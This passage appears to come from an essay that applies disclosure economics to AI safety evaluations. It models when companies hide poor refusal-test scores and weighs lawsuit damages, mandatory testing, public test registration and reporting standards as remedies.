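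T = (100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T)

This simplifies to T² + 200T = 10,000, so T is about 41. A company that scored 35 stays silent because customers will then assume its score is about 41. A company that scored 60 publishes its result. Customers know that some silent companies are hiding bad results, but they can't tell those companies from the untested ones.

For any chance q that a company ran the test, the threshold is 100s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q.

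| Chance that a company ran the test | Companies withhold scores below | Share of silent companies that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

More testing lowers the threshold slowly. Between the first two rows, the proportion of all companies that hide a score rises from 21% to 22%, because more companies have a score to hide.

The model leaves out some reasons for honesty, because its managers care only about the immediate price. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, notes that managers often publish bad news. They may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit.

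The threat of a lawsuit doesn't always encourage disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) studies sellers who must compensate buyers if someone discovers that they withheld information. Under a wide range of conditions, higher damages lead to less disclosure. Buyers pay more for a silent seller's product because they may get some of the money back, which makes silence more profitable.

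In the refusal example with a 50% chance of a test, the threshold rises from 41 to 45 if half of all hidden scores come to light and the company must then refund the overpayment. A fixed fine paid to a regulator wouldn't raise the threshold in this way, because customers wouldn't receive the money. Economists disagree about how damages affect disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) presents a model in which higher awards can make a company switch to full disclosure sooner.

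### Duties to test and to register tests

A law could require every company to run the same refusal test, which it would have to specify so that companies couldn't choose an easy one. If outsiders were sure that every company complied, a company's silence would have no innocent explanation, and Grossman's argument would apply. But if outsiders thought only 90% complied, companies could still hide scores below 24.

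A different law could require companies to register each test publicly before running it. A company that registered a test but published no score would then reveal that it had something to hide, while one that registered none would have no score to publish. Even partial information about which companies had run tests would help. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the threshold below which companies withhold information falls as investors become more likely to learn whether a company has received any.

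A register on its own could discourage testing, though. In the example with a 50% chance of a test, an untested company gets the price of a model that scores 41. A company that tests in secret can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so on average it gets the price of a model that scores 59. If a complete register showed who had tested, both kinds of company would get the price of a 50 on average. Testing would no longer bring any financial reward, and a company that had to pay for the test would be better off skipping it. (This assumes that a company doesn't know how good its model is before testing it.)

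Secrecy can encourage testing in other models too. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarises a 2009 paper by Henry, in which a researcher may do more research when nobody can see how much he has done, because his audience assumes that he reports selectively. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) describes a 2019 model by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, in which nearly everyone takes a test as its cost approaches zero, even though they can hide the result.

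The two duties therefore work better together. A duty to test keeps companies from avoiding bad news by not looking for it, and a register lets outsiders see whether companies complied and which results are missing. Neither stops a company from trying the test privately first and adjusting the model until it passes. A regulator could reduce that risk by running some tests itself. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) models an overseer who can test in two periods and wants the other side to disclose everything. The most efficient way to get full disclosure is to base the decision about the second test on whether the first period's news was good or bad for the other side, as well as on whether that side reported anything.

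*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes advance registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that companies may resist disclosing tests that found weak safeguards, but recommends that they at least disclose whether and how they have tried to break their own safeguards. A company that admits it ran such a test can't later claim that it had no result.

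Two proposed reporting standards would partly help outsiders check such claims. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests for chemical and biological dangers, gives a company's report full credit only if it states whether the company registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, what results would change its conclusions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a company tested earlier versions of its model without reporting the results. It also suggests publishing a hash of a private test plan, so that outsiders would know the company had planned a test and expect a result.
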